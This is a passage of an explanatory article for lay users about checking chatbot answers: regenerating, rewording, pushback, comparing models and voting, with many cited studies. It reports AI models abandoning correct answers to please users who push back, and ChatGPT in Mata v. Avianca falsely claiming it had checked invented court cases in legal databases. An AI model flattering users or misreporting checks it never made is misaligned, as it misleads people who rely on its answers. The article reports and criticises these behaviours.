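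The lowest of the twelve correlations belonged to the largest model, GPT-4.1, on the science questions. It gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples on 77% of those questions, and 48% of these high-agreement answers were wrong. The figure means more beside the error rate for all the science questions:

| Model, on the science questions | Most common answer wrong, all questions | Most common answer wrong, where at least 80% of samples agreed |
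|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 48% |

When GPT-4.1 was highly consistent on a question, a user could lower his estimate of the risk of error by only four percentage points. The model was just 1.2 times as likely to be highly consistent when its answer was right as when it was wrong. For the mini model reasoning step by step, the ratio was about 1.9.

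Ding suggests this may happen because the later stages of training, in which people's ratings shape the answers, concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be true. He didn't test this explanation.

Many of the errors recurred from one person to the next. On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every course member who asked, even though they had all written their own instructions. On several questions, everyone got the same wrong option in all 50 samples. No amount of regenerating would have raised a doubt about those. (A few of the questions seem to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer key, so some of these "errors" may not be the model's.)

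The questions tested were hard enough that GPT-4.1 got about half of them wrong, and a user with an everyday question is much more likely to get a correct answer. GPT-4.1 also dates from April 2025, is well behind current models, and doesn't do the long internal reasoning that many newer ones do before answering. These results therefore don't show that half of all consistent answers are wrong.

The pattern reappeared in a small check on newer models, which used 48 of the science questions and ten samples per question. Claude Opus 4.7 was highly consistent on 88% of the questions and wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model that was less consistent overall, was wrong on only 20% of its highly consistent answers. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models also sometimes gave the same wrong answer as each other, which matters more for choosing a second chatbot than for asking the first one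 again.

The best evidence for current models and easy questions comes from a Google paper, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It tested 18 models on 544 tasks that most people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a rule for rearranging letters. Each model attempted each task six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try.

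The tasks come in families of four close variants, and the researchers also calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, for sixteen correct answers in a row. By that standard, the same five models averaged 85.8%. Averaged across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model failed on all six attempts, and the rest came from tasks that it sometimes got right.

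A drop of this kind is unavoidable when one wrong answer in sixteen counts as failure, but it was surprisingly small for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors had been scattered at random, it would have answered correctly all sixteen times for only about 70% of the families. It did so for 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated on the same few tasks.

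The published results can also be used to calculate how strong the evidence from four matching answers to a single question would be. The last column below assumes the worst case, in which a model that was wrong all four times gave the same wrong answer each time.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all four tries | Wrong on all four tries | Share of matching sets of four that are right, at worst |
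|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 2.1% | 97.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 4.7% | 95.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 14.6% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 16.4% | 76% |

More than nine in ten of GPT-6.2 Astra's wrong answers would be followed by three more wrong ones, so three more attempts could reveal very few of its errors. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, the figure would be about half, so asking again would catch a much larger share. Repetition seems to miss a larger share of the remaining errors when the model is better. This agrees with Ding's result for GPT-4.1, though neither study proves a general rule.

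Humanity's First Exam does not sample the questions people normally ask. Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of their trial models had failed. The models could not search the web, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture. Recurring errors may be more or less common on questions about medicine or tax.

### Rewording the question

Rewording a question changes the text that the model starts from, which changes the probability of every possible answer. Rewording can therefore remove an error that persists when the answer is regenerated.

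Kelly and colleagues tested models on families of four variants of a task, with six attempts at each variant. Among the families where a model failed any variant, each of the twelve best models failed only one and got the other three right on all six attempts in 61% to 85% of cases. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but models rarely failed the other three. The variants changed details such as names or layout, and sometimes the correct answer, so they differed more than most users' rephrasings would. The results still show that a model can consistently fail a task while reliably succeeding at a nearly identical one.

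Ding found something similar by shuffling the four options of 48 science questions. A model that knows the answer should choose it wherever it appears in the list. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of the questions, and the mini model's on 35%. Both also chose option D much less often than the others, whatever it contained, so part of their apparent confidence in an answer was a preference for its position.

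People rarely give a chatbot four lettered options, but they often ask whether something is A or B, and they can easily ask again with B first. Rewording the question to reverse the expected answer also helps. The man who asked whether he could take the painkiller with his tablets could open a new chat and ask whether people on those tablets should avoid that painkiller. If the chatbot says yes both times, at least one answer is wrong, which he can find out in a minute without any medical knowledge.

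The wording should also avoid hinting at an answer. A question like "It's fine to take these together for a few days, isn't it?" encourages the chatbot to agree, so five such agreements are weaker evidence than one answer to a neutral question.

Another approach is to ask about related facts. Xu and colleagues took facts that four open models each answered correctly every time and asked the models roughly eight related questions about each fact. They then exposed the models to misleading context. Accuracy fell by 11 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model, for facts where the model had done well on the related questions, and by 23 to 29 points where it had done badly.

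The experiment started with correct answers, so it measures how stable a model's answer is, not whether the answer is true. A user can still apply the method, because some neighbouring facts are easier to check than the original one. If a chatbot names the mayor who opened the bridge, but the town's website shows that the mayor took office ten years after the year the chatbot gave for the opening, the year or the name must be wrong.

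### Replying "are you sure?"

The check that feels most natural, typing "are you sure?", is the least like a fresh attempt because the first answer and the user's doubt are still in the conversation.

*Certainty robustness* (2026), a study of how models respond to this question, describes four possible outcomes. The model may keep a right answer, replace a right answer with a wrong one, correct a wrong answer, or repeat a wrong one. The user sees only whether the answer changed, so he can't tell which outcome occurred.

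The question gives the model no new information about bridges or painkillers, but it does suggest that the user is dissatisfied. Since training rewards answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like being agreed with, a model can learn to change its answer whether or not it was right. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. A changed answer may therefore reflect sycophancy more than the model's knowledge of the subject.

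*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) measured how pushback changed the answers of two small open models, one from the Qwen family and one from Llama. Pushback changed 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers to wrong ones, but only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong answers to right ones. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because each question has several wrong answers and only one right one, but the difference is still large.

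Suppose a chatbot behaved like the Qwen model and first answered 80% of questions correctly. Pushback would turn a right answer into a wrong one on about 33% of all questions and a wrong answer into a right one on 2.5%, so accuracy would fall to 49%. When only one of the two answers was right, it would be the first one about thirteen times out of fourteen, so a user who accepted the new answer would usually be replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

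The leading chatbots run on much larger models, and their behavior under pushback varies. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed about 760,000 short exchanges with eleven frontier models. In each, the user responded to a model's answer with one scripted line of pushback, and the result was compared with an identical exchange without that line. On questions with a true answer, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any working.

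A model's reaction to one kind of pushback was also a poor guide to its reaction to another. Some lines stated the opposite of the model's answer, and others only questioned it. Huang and Zhang ranked the models by how much each kind of line affected them, and the two rankings were almost unrelated. A chatbot that keeps its answer when told "that's wrong" may still change it when asked "are you sure?".

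A change of answer is somewhat informative. In the same experiment, pushback had several times more effect on questions where a model was close to undecided, so an answer that changes at the first challenge is more likely to be one the model was unsure of. But in the cases with the largest effects, questions on which the model was certain still accounted for about half of the total effect. Models that had to answer yes or no under pressure also shifted toward "no". If the man asks "are you sure that's safe?" and the chatbot now says it isn't, the form of the question may have influenced the new answer as much as the pharmacology did.

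The subject matters too. *Who Flips?* (2026) found that models yielded more readily to plausible arguments for wrong answers on moral disputes, security studies and professional law than on mathematics. This is unfortunate because mathematical errors are often easier to check, while a layperson with a legal question has little else to rely on.

Repeatedly disagreeing with a chatbot makes its answers less reliable. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a study in which 15 models first gave factual answers about the climate and researchers then disagreed with them repeatedly. Every model eventually accepted false claims, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) notes that this doesn't mean every model changed every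 answer. Still, if a user keeps objecting until a chatbot agrees, the agreement mainly reflects the user's persistence.

The evidence that challenging a model without giving an argument helps it notice its mistakes is poor. In *Not One Belief* (2026), such challenges turned correct answers into wrong ones, but neither they nor simply asking again corrected wrong answers. Huang and Zhang's self-correcting model is an exception, and it suggests that users should look for a calculation or source that lets them check the new answer. An apology alone gives no reason to prefer the new answer to the first.

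Asking for a confidence score doesn't solve the problem either. Ding had GPT-4.1 mini rate its confidence from 0 to 100 on 50 of the science questions. The correlation between these ratings and correctness was 0.21, compared with 0.31 for self-consistency. With so few questions, that difference is too small to mean much.

A chatbot can also repeat a false answer when asked to check it, as in the most famous failure of this kind of check. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit against an airline, the passenger's lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research. In March 2023, his firm filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was a real case, and it replied that it was. When he asked for its source, it apologised for the confusion and said that it had double-checked and that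 the case could be found on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. He then asked whether the other cases were fake, and it replied that they were real too.

Neither the airline's lawyers nor the court could find the decisions. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

ChatGPT had not double-checked anything. It had no legal database to look in, and a claim to have checked is a likely continuation of a conversation in which someone asks for a source. Every answer Schwartz got also followed earlier text that treated the cases as real. If he had opened several new chats and asked in each what the court decided in *Varghese*, he might well have got different stories, the kind of inconsistency SelfCheckGPT was designed to find. Looking the case up in one of the databases ChatGPT had named would have shown in a few minutes whether it was real.

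### What three to five fresh attempts can show

A lay user learns the most from asking the same chatbot again by opening a new chat for each attempt, with memory off, and wording the question neutrally. It helps to write down the key detail in each answer, such as the year, the amount or the yes or no, because long answers can sound alike but differ on that detail. Rewording the question in one or two of the attempts makes the check somewhat stronger.

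Asking the chatbot again is less likely to expose an error that it repeats often. The table shows the chance that at least one later attempt will differ from a wrong first answer.

| Share of samples that give this wrong answer | Three attempts in all | Five attempts in all |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 91% | 99% |
| 60% | 64% | 87% |
| 80% | 36% | 59% |
| 95% | 10% | 19% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Three attempts are enough to catch most errors that come from guessing. Going from three to five helps most in the middle rows of the table, where the model often, but not always, gives the same wrong answer. In the bottom rows, even five attempts usually miss the error, and Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that many of the best models' mistakes are of this kind.

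Five matching answers don't show that a model always gives that answer. A model that gives its usual answer only 55% of the time will still give it five times in a row in about one of every twenty sets of five. The user can conclude only that the answer is probably the model's usual one.

Asking more than five times is rarely worth the trouble. When Ding simulated stopping as soon as a consensus had formed, the procedure needed about 20 samples on average instead of 50 and was wrong just as often. After five attempts, someone will usually learn more from reading a reliable page on the subject than from asking again.

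If the attempts disagree, the model has no settled answer to the question as the user worded it. A three-to-two majority isn't enough reason to accept an answer, because the more common answer can be wrong, as on the mirror question. It's more useful to find the point on which the answers differ, then look it up or ask a professional about it.

An answer that differs from the rest can still be worth following up. Suppose four of the man's five answers are that a few days of the painkiller are safe, and the fifth includes a warning that some common painkillers can raise blood pressure and make certain blood pressure tablets less effective. He still doesn't know which answer applies to him, but he can ask his pharmacist about that specific risk.

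## Choosing chatbots that make different mistakes

A second chatbot can expose a mistake that the first one repeats every time it is asked, as long as the second doesn't make the same mistake. Using another company's chatbot makes a shared mistake less likely, but not by as much as most people would expect.

Software engineers ran into the same problem with human programmers. In the 1980s some of them hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program, expecting the versions to fail on different inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, and each version ran on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than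 99.9% of the time. Yet two or more versions failed on the same case 1,255 times, far more often than if their failures had been independent, and in two of those cases eight versions failed.

Some of the student programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works on paper but not with the rounded numbers a computer uses. They didn't have to copy each other to do this, because competent people tended to go wrong on the same parts of the problem. The companies that build chatbots are less independent than those students were, since they train their models on much of the same text and sometimes on the output of each other's models.

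### How often different models give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two wrong answers matched. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results, one run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the other, Helm, run by Stanford University.

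| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, when both were wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Rate if both picked a wrong option at random | 13% | 33% |
| Change if both models come from one company | +7 points | +2 points |
| Change if both share an architecture | +8 points | not available |
| Change if both are clearly more accurate than average | +5 points | +14 points |

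"Clearly more accurate" means more accurate by one standard deviation, which usually puts a model ahead of about five-sixths of the others. Accuracy mattered far more than company on Helm, but slightly less than company or architecture on Hugging Face. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Their differences from human ratings were also strongly correlated, but the effect of sharing a company was too small to distinguish from chance.

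The comparison with random guessing shows that models' mistakes overlap, but not that they overlap more than people's do. A good exam makes some wrong options tempting, so two students who both get a question wrong would also pick the same wrong answer more than a third of the time.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA, which corrects for accuracy in another way:

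CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were independent. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than that, and 1 means that they always agree. In the earlier worked example, the correlated chatbots agreed on 76.6% of questions and the independent ones on 65.3%, so the correlated pair has a CAPA of 0.113 divided by 0.347, or about 0.33. (The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, and not just its final choice.)

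Goel and colleagues sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Average CAPA rose with accuracy. Since no pair shared a developer, the trend can't simply reflect companies releasing several versions of one model.

Newer models show the same overlap. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Two of them were wrong together about 7.7 times as often as they would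 have been if their errors were independent.

Chatbots give the same wrong answer more often in some subjects than in others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), the failures of five models on everyday calculations overlapped only partly, with pairwise correlations between 0.38 and 0.65.

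Models also resemble each other on requests that have no wrong answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 answers to each from every model, and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means practically identical. When asked to describe an iPhone case, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or text from other models may be the cause, but they didn't test either explanation.

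The scores make the models look more alike than they are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, because they are about the same thing. Some similarity remained after the researchers allowed for this. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80% of the answers compared time to a river. But neither study asked people to do the same task, and many people would probably have thought of a river too.

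Similar writing is also a poor guide to shared factual errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to use 38 models' open-ended answers to predict which pairs would give the same wrong answers on ten tests. They measured how differently two models construct text by checking how much one model's answer helps a computer compress the other's. Pairs that constructed text more differently shared somewhat fewer wrong answers (a correlation of −0.22). After they accounted for this, differences in what the answers meant did not predict fewer shared mistakes.

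### Why separately built models make the same mistakes

The most obvious cause of shared mistakes is overlapping training text, but outsiders can document the overlap only for older models. OpenAI took 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, its 2020 model, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Meta took 82% of the mix for its first Llama model, in 2023, from the same archive. The leading companies now publish little about their training text, so outsiders can only infer that current chatbots overlap, though the inference is fairly safe.

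Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model answers a question better when more of its training documents mention the relevant fact, and worse when it is retrained without those documents. Models trained on similar text should therefore lack many of the same obscure facts. They can also learn the same popular errors. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. People answered 94% of them truthfully, and the best model answered 58% truthfully. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, apparently because they had learned the misconceptions better. Later training has improved on those results, but the experiment shows that getting better at imitating text doesn't by itself remove errors that are common in it.

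More recently, *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) questioned four models about 300 writing systems. The models credited scripts with the same features too often or too rarely, and the correlation between their deviations averaged 0.91. The paper attributes this pattern to the models' training text, though it did not examine that text. The explanation is plausible because one company's design choices would be unlikely to produce the same pattern in four models.

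Models also learn from each other's output. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released smaller models made by training Alibaba and Meta models on answers written by its own R1. Models trained on recent web pages also learn from text that chatbots wrote. It is uncertain how many shared factual errors this causes. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style much more than its knowledge. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can pick up another's quirks even from unrelated data. A model trained on number sequences written by a model that favoured owls came to favour owls too, but only if both had started from the same base model. How much companies train on each other's output is also unknown.

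There is much better evidence that chatbots make the same mistakes when they share a base model, which is a trained model that developers use as the starting point for others. Kim and colleagues found that a Llama model that can read images and the text-only Llama model it was built on gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the business-software firm Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

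A model's architecture, the design of its network, probably matters less than its base model. The 8 points that Kim and colleagues found for sharing an architecture may partly reflect shared base models, because developers who build on an existing model usually keep its architecture. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that even using models with Mamba, a very different architecture, might not make errors much more diverse. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered their error correlation but hardly changed how often both accepted the same false claim.

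Feedback training could make models more alike because raters everywhere tend to reward the same qualities, such as confidence and completeness, but the evidence is mixed. The trend that Goel and colleagues found was stronger in models that developers had trained further to follow instructions. But when Hossain and colleagues gave three small models feedback training on about 200 examples, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. That result is weak evidence about the much longer training that commercial chatbots receive.

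Some questions are simply hard or misleading for every model, as the anti-missile program was for the students. Chen found signs of this when he gave models the same 79 science questions with and without multiple-choice options. With the options, at least one model was always right. Without them, every model was wrong on 10 of the 79. Multiple-choice tests can hide a shared gap in knowledge, because in a large group some model will usually pick the right letter by luck. People mostly ask chatbots questions without options. (The models' wrong answers to the 10 questions may have differed from each other, in which case a user who compared them would have noticed a problem.)

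Question difficulty does not seem to fully explain why models make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues found models only slightly more similar on harder questions. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between leading models' errors barely changed on one test and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. But they judged difficulty by how well small open models did, so a question that misleads only well-informed models would look easy.

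Multiple-choice tests can also create patterns that have nothing to do with knowledge. Models that lack the same piece of knowledge should fail the same group of questions. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for such groups in the answers of 24 small models to 500 questions, and found questions that models tended to get right or wrong together. But when Ali moved the options to different letters, the largest pattern, apart from differences in overall skill, followed the letter of the correct answer rather than the content of the question.

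The pattern depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time and so appeared able to answer any question whose correct option was A. When Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right with the options in all four positions, little of the pattern remained. The remainder came mainly from pairs of nearly identical models, such as two successive releases of Llama, and possibly from Llama-3.2-1B.

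Ali's result calls for caution in interpreting correlated errors, but letter preference can't explain why wrong answers match as often as they do. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models that were both wrong about an image chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the answers among the questions, which preserves each model's letter preferences, the rate fell to 26% or 27%. Shared habits can still matter when there is nothing to know. In an experiment by Yegor Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, described in the next section, different models' answers were correlated even for random strings.

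### Whether better models share more mistakes

Kim et al., Goel et al. and Hossain et al. all found that more accurate models made more similar errors. This does not necessarily mean that agreement between the best chatbots is weaker evidence than agreement between mediocre ones.

Mistakes in a test's answer key can make models' errors look correlated. Suppose that 4% of the answers in the key to a two-option test are wrong, and that the models' real errors are independent. Good models will answer most of the faulty questions correctly and be marked wrong on the same ones. The table shows the error correlation that this alone would produce if leading models really err on 4% of questions and small ones on a third. It also shows the correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured.

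| Pair of models | Correlation from the faulty key alone | Correlation measured |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models | 0.46 | 0.40 to 0.56 |
| A leading model and a small one | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Two small models | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The first two rows match well, but this doesn't show that 4% of the answer key in their test was wrong. The 4% is an invented figure, and the same correlations would appear if the key were right and all the leading models made the same mistakes. Statistics alone can't distinguish these two cases, so someone who knows the subject has to look at the questions.

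In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) worked with a team of physicists to examine 152 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. The questions came from three tests drawn from public sources. The model was at fault on only four of them. In the other 148, the question or its official answer was faulty, or the grading software had failed to recognise a correct answer, for instance because it was written as an equivalent formula. Many of the errors that the best models appear to share on such tests may therefore not be real errors.

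The problem extends beyond physics. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that several widely used tests contain more faulty questions than the number of errors reported for leading models. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that mistakes in MMLU-Pro's answer key have spread to newer tests built from it. MMLU-Pro is one of the two tests on which Goel and colleagues found their trend.

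But faulty keys can't account for that whole trend. Many of the open models that Goel and colleagues compared got around half of the MMLU-Pro questions wrong, far more than the number of faulty questions could explain. And when models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key isn't necessarily wrong. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a hand check of three suspicious science questions. Independent evidence indicated a wrong key for only one of them. Another was ambiguous, and on the third the models had apparently chosen a plausible wrong option. Even after Ansari and colleagues had corrected a harder set of physics questions written by experts, GPT-5.6-Sol got about a fifth of them wrong.

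The other reason is that better models make fewer errors. In the test by Hossain and colleagues, small open models were right about 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20. The formula for false agreement given earlier implies that two of them would both be wrong on 16% of questions, while two leading models that are right 92% of the time would both be wrong on only 4.8%, even with a correlation of 0.56. If two small models agree, there is a 25% chance their answer is wrong, compared with 5% for the two leading models.

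Agreement also improves the odds that an answer is correct by about the same factor for small models (1.5) as for leading ones (1.6), so the leading models' higher error correlation is no reason to prefer worse chatbots. But because of that correlation, agreement from a second leading chatbot reduces the risk of error only from 8% to 5%. If their errors were independent, the risk would fall to 0.8%.

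### Which second chatbot to open

Someone who already uses a leading chatbot could check it against another product that runs on the same model, a leading chatbot from another developer, or a very different but less accurate small model. The table shows estimates of how each option would perform on two-option questions if the first chatbot is right 92% of the time. The figures for the leading and small models come from Hossain and colleagues' measurements. For two products on one model, the table uses the error correlation of 0.80 that Chen found between repeated samples from a single model.

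| Second chatbot | How often the two disagree | Agreed answers that are wrong | Disagreements in which the first chatbot is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another product on the same model | 3% | 6.7% | 50% |
| Leading model from another developer | 6% | 5.1% | 50% |
| Small, different model | 35% | 5.5% | 13% |
| Equally good, with independent errors (hypothetical) | 15% | 0.8% | 50% |

Asking a second chatbot that runs on the same model does the least to reduce the risk of a shared mistake. It amounts to asking the first chatbot again, except that the company's instructions to the model and the web pages it finds may differ.

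Choosing a different model matters more than choosing a different company. Chen found that the errors of two models from one developer had an average correlation of 0.53 on the easier tests, compared with 0.46 for models from different developers. On the harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Hossain and colleagues found no advantage, with 0.40 between Google's Gemini models and 0.42 between leading models from different companies. Using a model from another developer is still better, because it takes no extra effort and avoids comparing two versions of nearly the same model. The two chatbots may still rely on the same web page, which requires separate checks.

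A chatbot's brand doesn't always reveal who developed the model behind it. In September 2025, for example, Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude as an alternative to OpenAI's models in the business version of Copilot. Apps such as Perplexity and Poe let users choose among models from several companies. The most reliable place to find the model's name is the menu where users select it, followed by the company's help pages or release notes. A setting such as "auto" may switch models from one question to the next, so anyone comparing chatbots should pick a named model in each app.

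Asking the chatbot which model it runs on is less reliable. Its answer comes from its training text and any instructions the company has added, and either can be misleading. In December 2024, when users asked DeepSeek's new V3 model what it was, the answer was often ChatGPT, probably because the model's training text contained many of ChatGPT's answers.

If the company doesn't name the model, a user can compare the chatbots' mistakes in a subject he knows well. He needs about a dozen questions that chatbots tend to get wrong, ideally ones with many possible wrong answers, such as dates or names. A few matching errors are weak evidence, because unrelated models often make the same common mistakes. If nearly all the wrong answers match, including the unusual ones, the two chatbots probably run on the same model or closely related ones. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in text-unicorn and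 Palmyra, though they had thousands of questions to compare.

A small model's errors have a correlation of only 0.07 with those of a leading chatbot. The small model would expose 55% of the leading chatbot's errors, while a second leading chatbot would expose 40%. But the small model would also disagree on more than a third of all questions, and the first chatbot would be right in seven out of eight of those cases. Someone who can't judge the answers would have to look up about eight disagreements to find one error, compared with two when using a second leading chatbot. When the small model agrees, the answer is no more likely to be right than when a second leading chatbot agrees.

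A weaker second chatbot may be worth consulting if mistakes would be very serious and the user can easily look up the answer whenever the two chatbots disagree. Otherwise, the man with the painkiller would do better with a chatbot from another developer that is about as accurate as the one he already uses.

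## Taking a vote among several chatbots

If a second chatbot can expose some of the first one's mistakes, a third and a fourth might expose more. Suppose the man with the painkiller puts his question to five chatbots, and four of them answer that a few days' use is safe. He can accept the majority answer, and he can also use the four-to-one split to judge how confident to be. Researchers have tested both uses, and their results seem to conflict. Some found that voting beats the alternatives, while others found that it adds nothing. Much of the conflict arises because they compared the vote with different things.

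### How to hold a vote

Each chatbot should get the same neutrally worded question in a new chat, with no hint of what the others answered. Each model should get only one vote, which is easiest to arrange by using one leading chatbot from each of several developers.

The user then groups the answers by meaning, as in the semantic entropy method. Chatbots often reach the same conclusion but attach different conditions. "Safe for a few days" and "safe for a few days unless you have kidney disease" are the same answer for most people, but not for someone with kidney disease. It helps to decide which details matter before reading the answers. An answer that only advises asking a pharmacist doesn't count as a vote for either side.

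When a question has more than two possible answers, the most common one may fall short of a majority. If two of five chatbots agree and the other three each give a different answer, most experiments would still score the shared answer as the winner, but a user can conclude only that the question is hard for chatbots.

A vote of three is decided once the first two chatbots agree, because the third can't change the result. Liu tested a similar shortcut with four models. Two of them answered every problem, and the other two answered only when the first two disagreed. On all five tests, the shortcut was as accurate as always asking all four. It used an average of 2.2 answers per problem on competition mathematics and 3.4 on graduate-level science. But stopping early gives up the extra confidence that a third or fourth matching answer would bring.

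### The majority against the best single model

Kohli gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven families and asked whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The nine votes were equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones. The majority was right on 72% of the pairs, whereas it would have been right on about 94% if the models' errors had been independent.

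The table compares the majority with the best single model on that task, on three others that Kohli set the same models, and on the 305 multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*

| Task | Models voting | Majority right | Best single model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task with other sentences | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
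| Which of two events better explains a story? | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Which of two chatbot answers is better? | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law, four options | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The majority vote did as well as the best model once and worse four times. On the law questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right option 98.4% of the time, but that option often lost the vote because models that got a question wrong mostly chose the same wrong option.

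The same votes look much better when compared with the average model. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy in the first task, 4.5 points below their majority vote. The 15 models averaged 74.6% on Colombian law, almost ten points below their majority vote, which beat 11 of them.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best chatbot in the group, even if all the chatbots' errors are independent. Suppose one chatbot is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and two others are right on 70%. The two weaker chatbots change the result only when they both disagree with the strong one. They correct a wrong answer on 4.9% of questions (10% × 70% × 70%) but overrule a right one on 8.1% (90% × 30% × 30%). The vote is therefore right on 86.8% of questions, compared with the 90% the user would get by asking only the strong chatbot.

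If the strong chatbot were right 90% of the time and each of the two weaker ones 80%, the majority would be right 92.8% of the time, assuming independent errors. The vote beats the strong chatbot alone only if the odds that each weaker one is right exceed the square root of the strong one's odds. Here the strong one's odds are 9 to 1, so each weaker one needs odds better than 3 to 1, or an accuracy above 75%. Correlated errors change these figures, but the vote still helps only if the weaker chatbots outvote the strong one more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

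Chen found the same effect in real models. Fifteen models can form 455 groups of three, and Chen compared each group's majority with its best member. On average the majority did worse, by 2 points on a mix of easier tests and by 10 points on a harder one. But when Chen used six models of similar accuracy, combining the answers of three different models beat combining three samples from the best of them, by 2.7 points on average. In a similar comparison on mathematics, the advantage was 2 points, small enough to be chance.

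Adding a chatbot to a panel can make its majority vote less accurate. Kohli removed each of the nine judges in turn, and in six cases the majority vote of the remaining eight was more accurate than that of all nine. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its accuracy was about average. Its errors closely matched those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, so the three often voted the same way.

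Groups of chatbots with the same accuracy and the same correlation between pairs can still differ greatly in how often their majority vote is right. In the invented example below, three chatbots called X, Y and Z answer four yes-or-no questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in group A | nobody | X and Y | X and Z | Y and Z | once |
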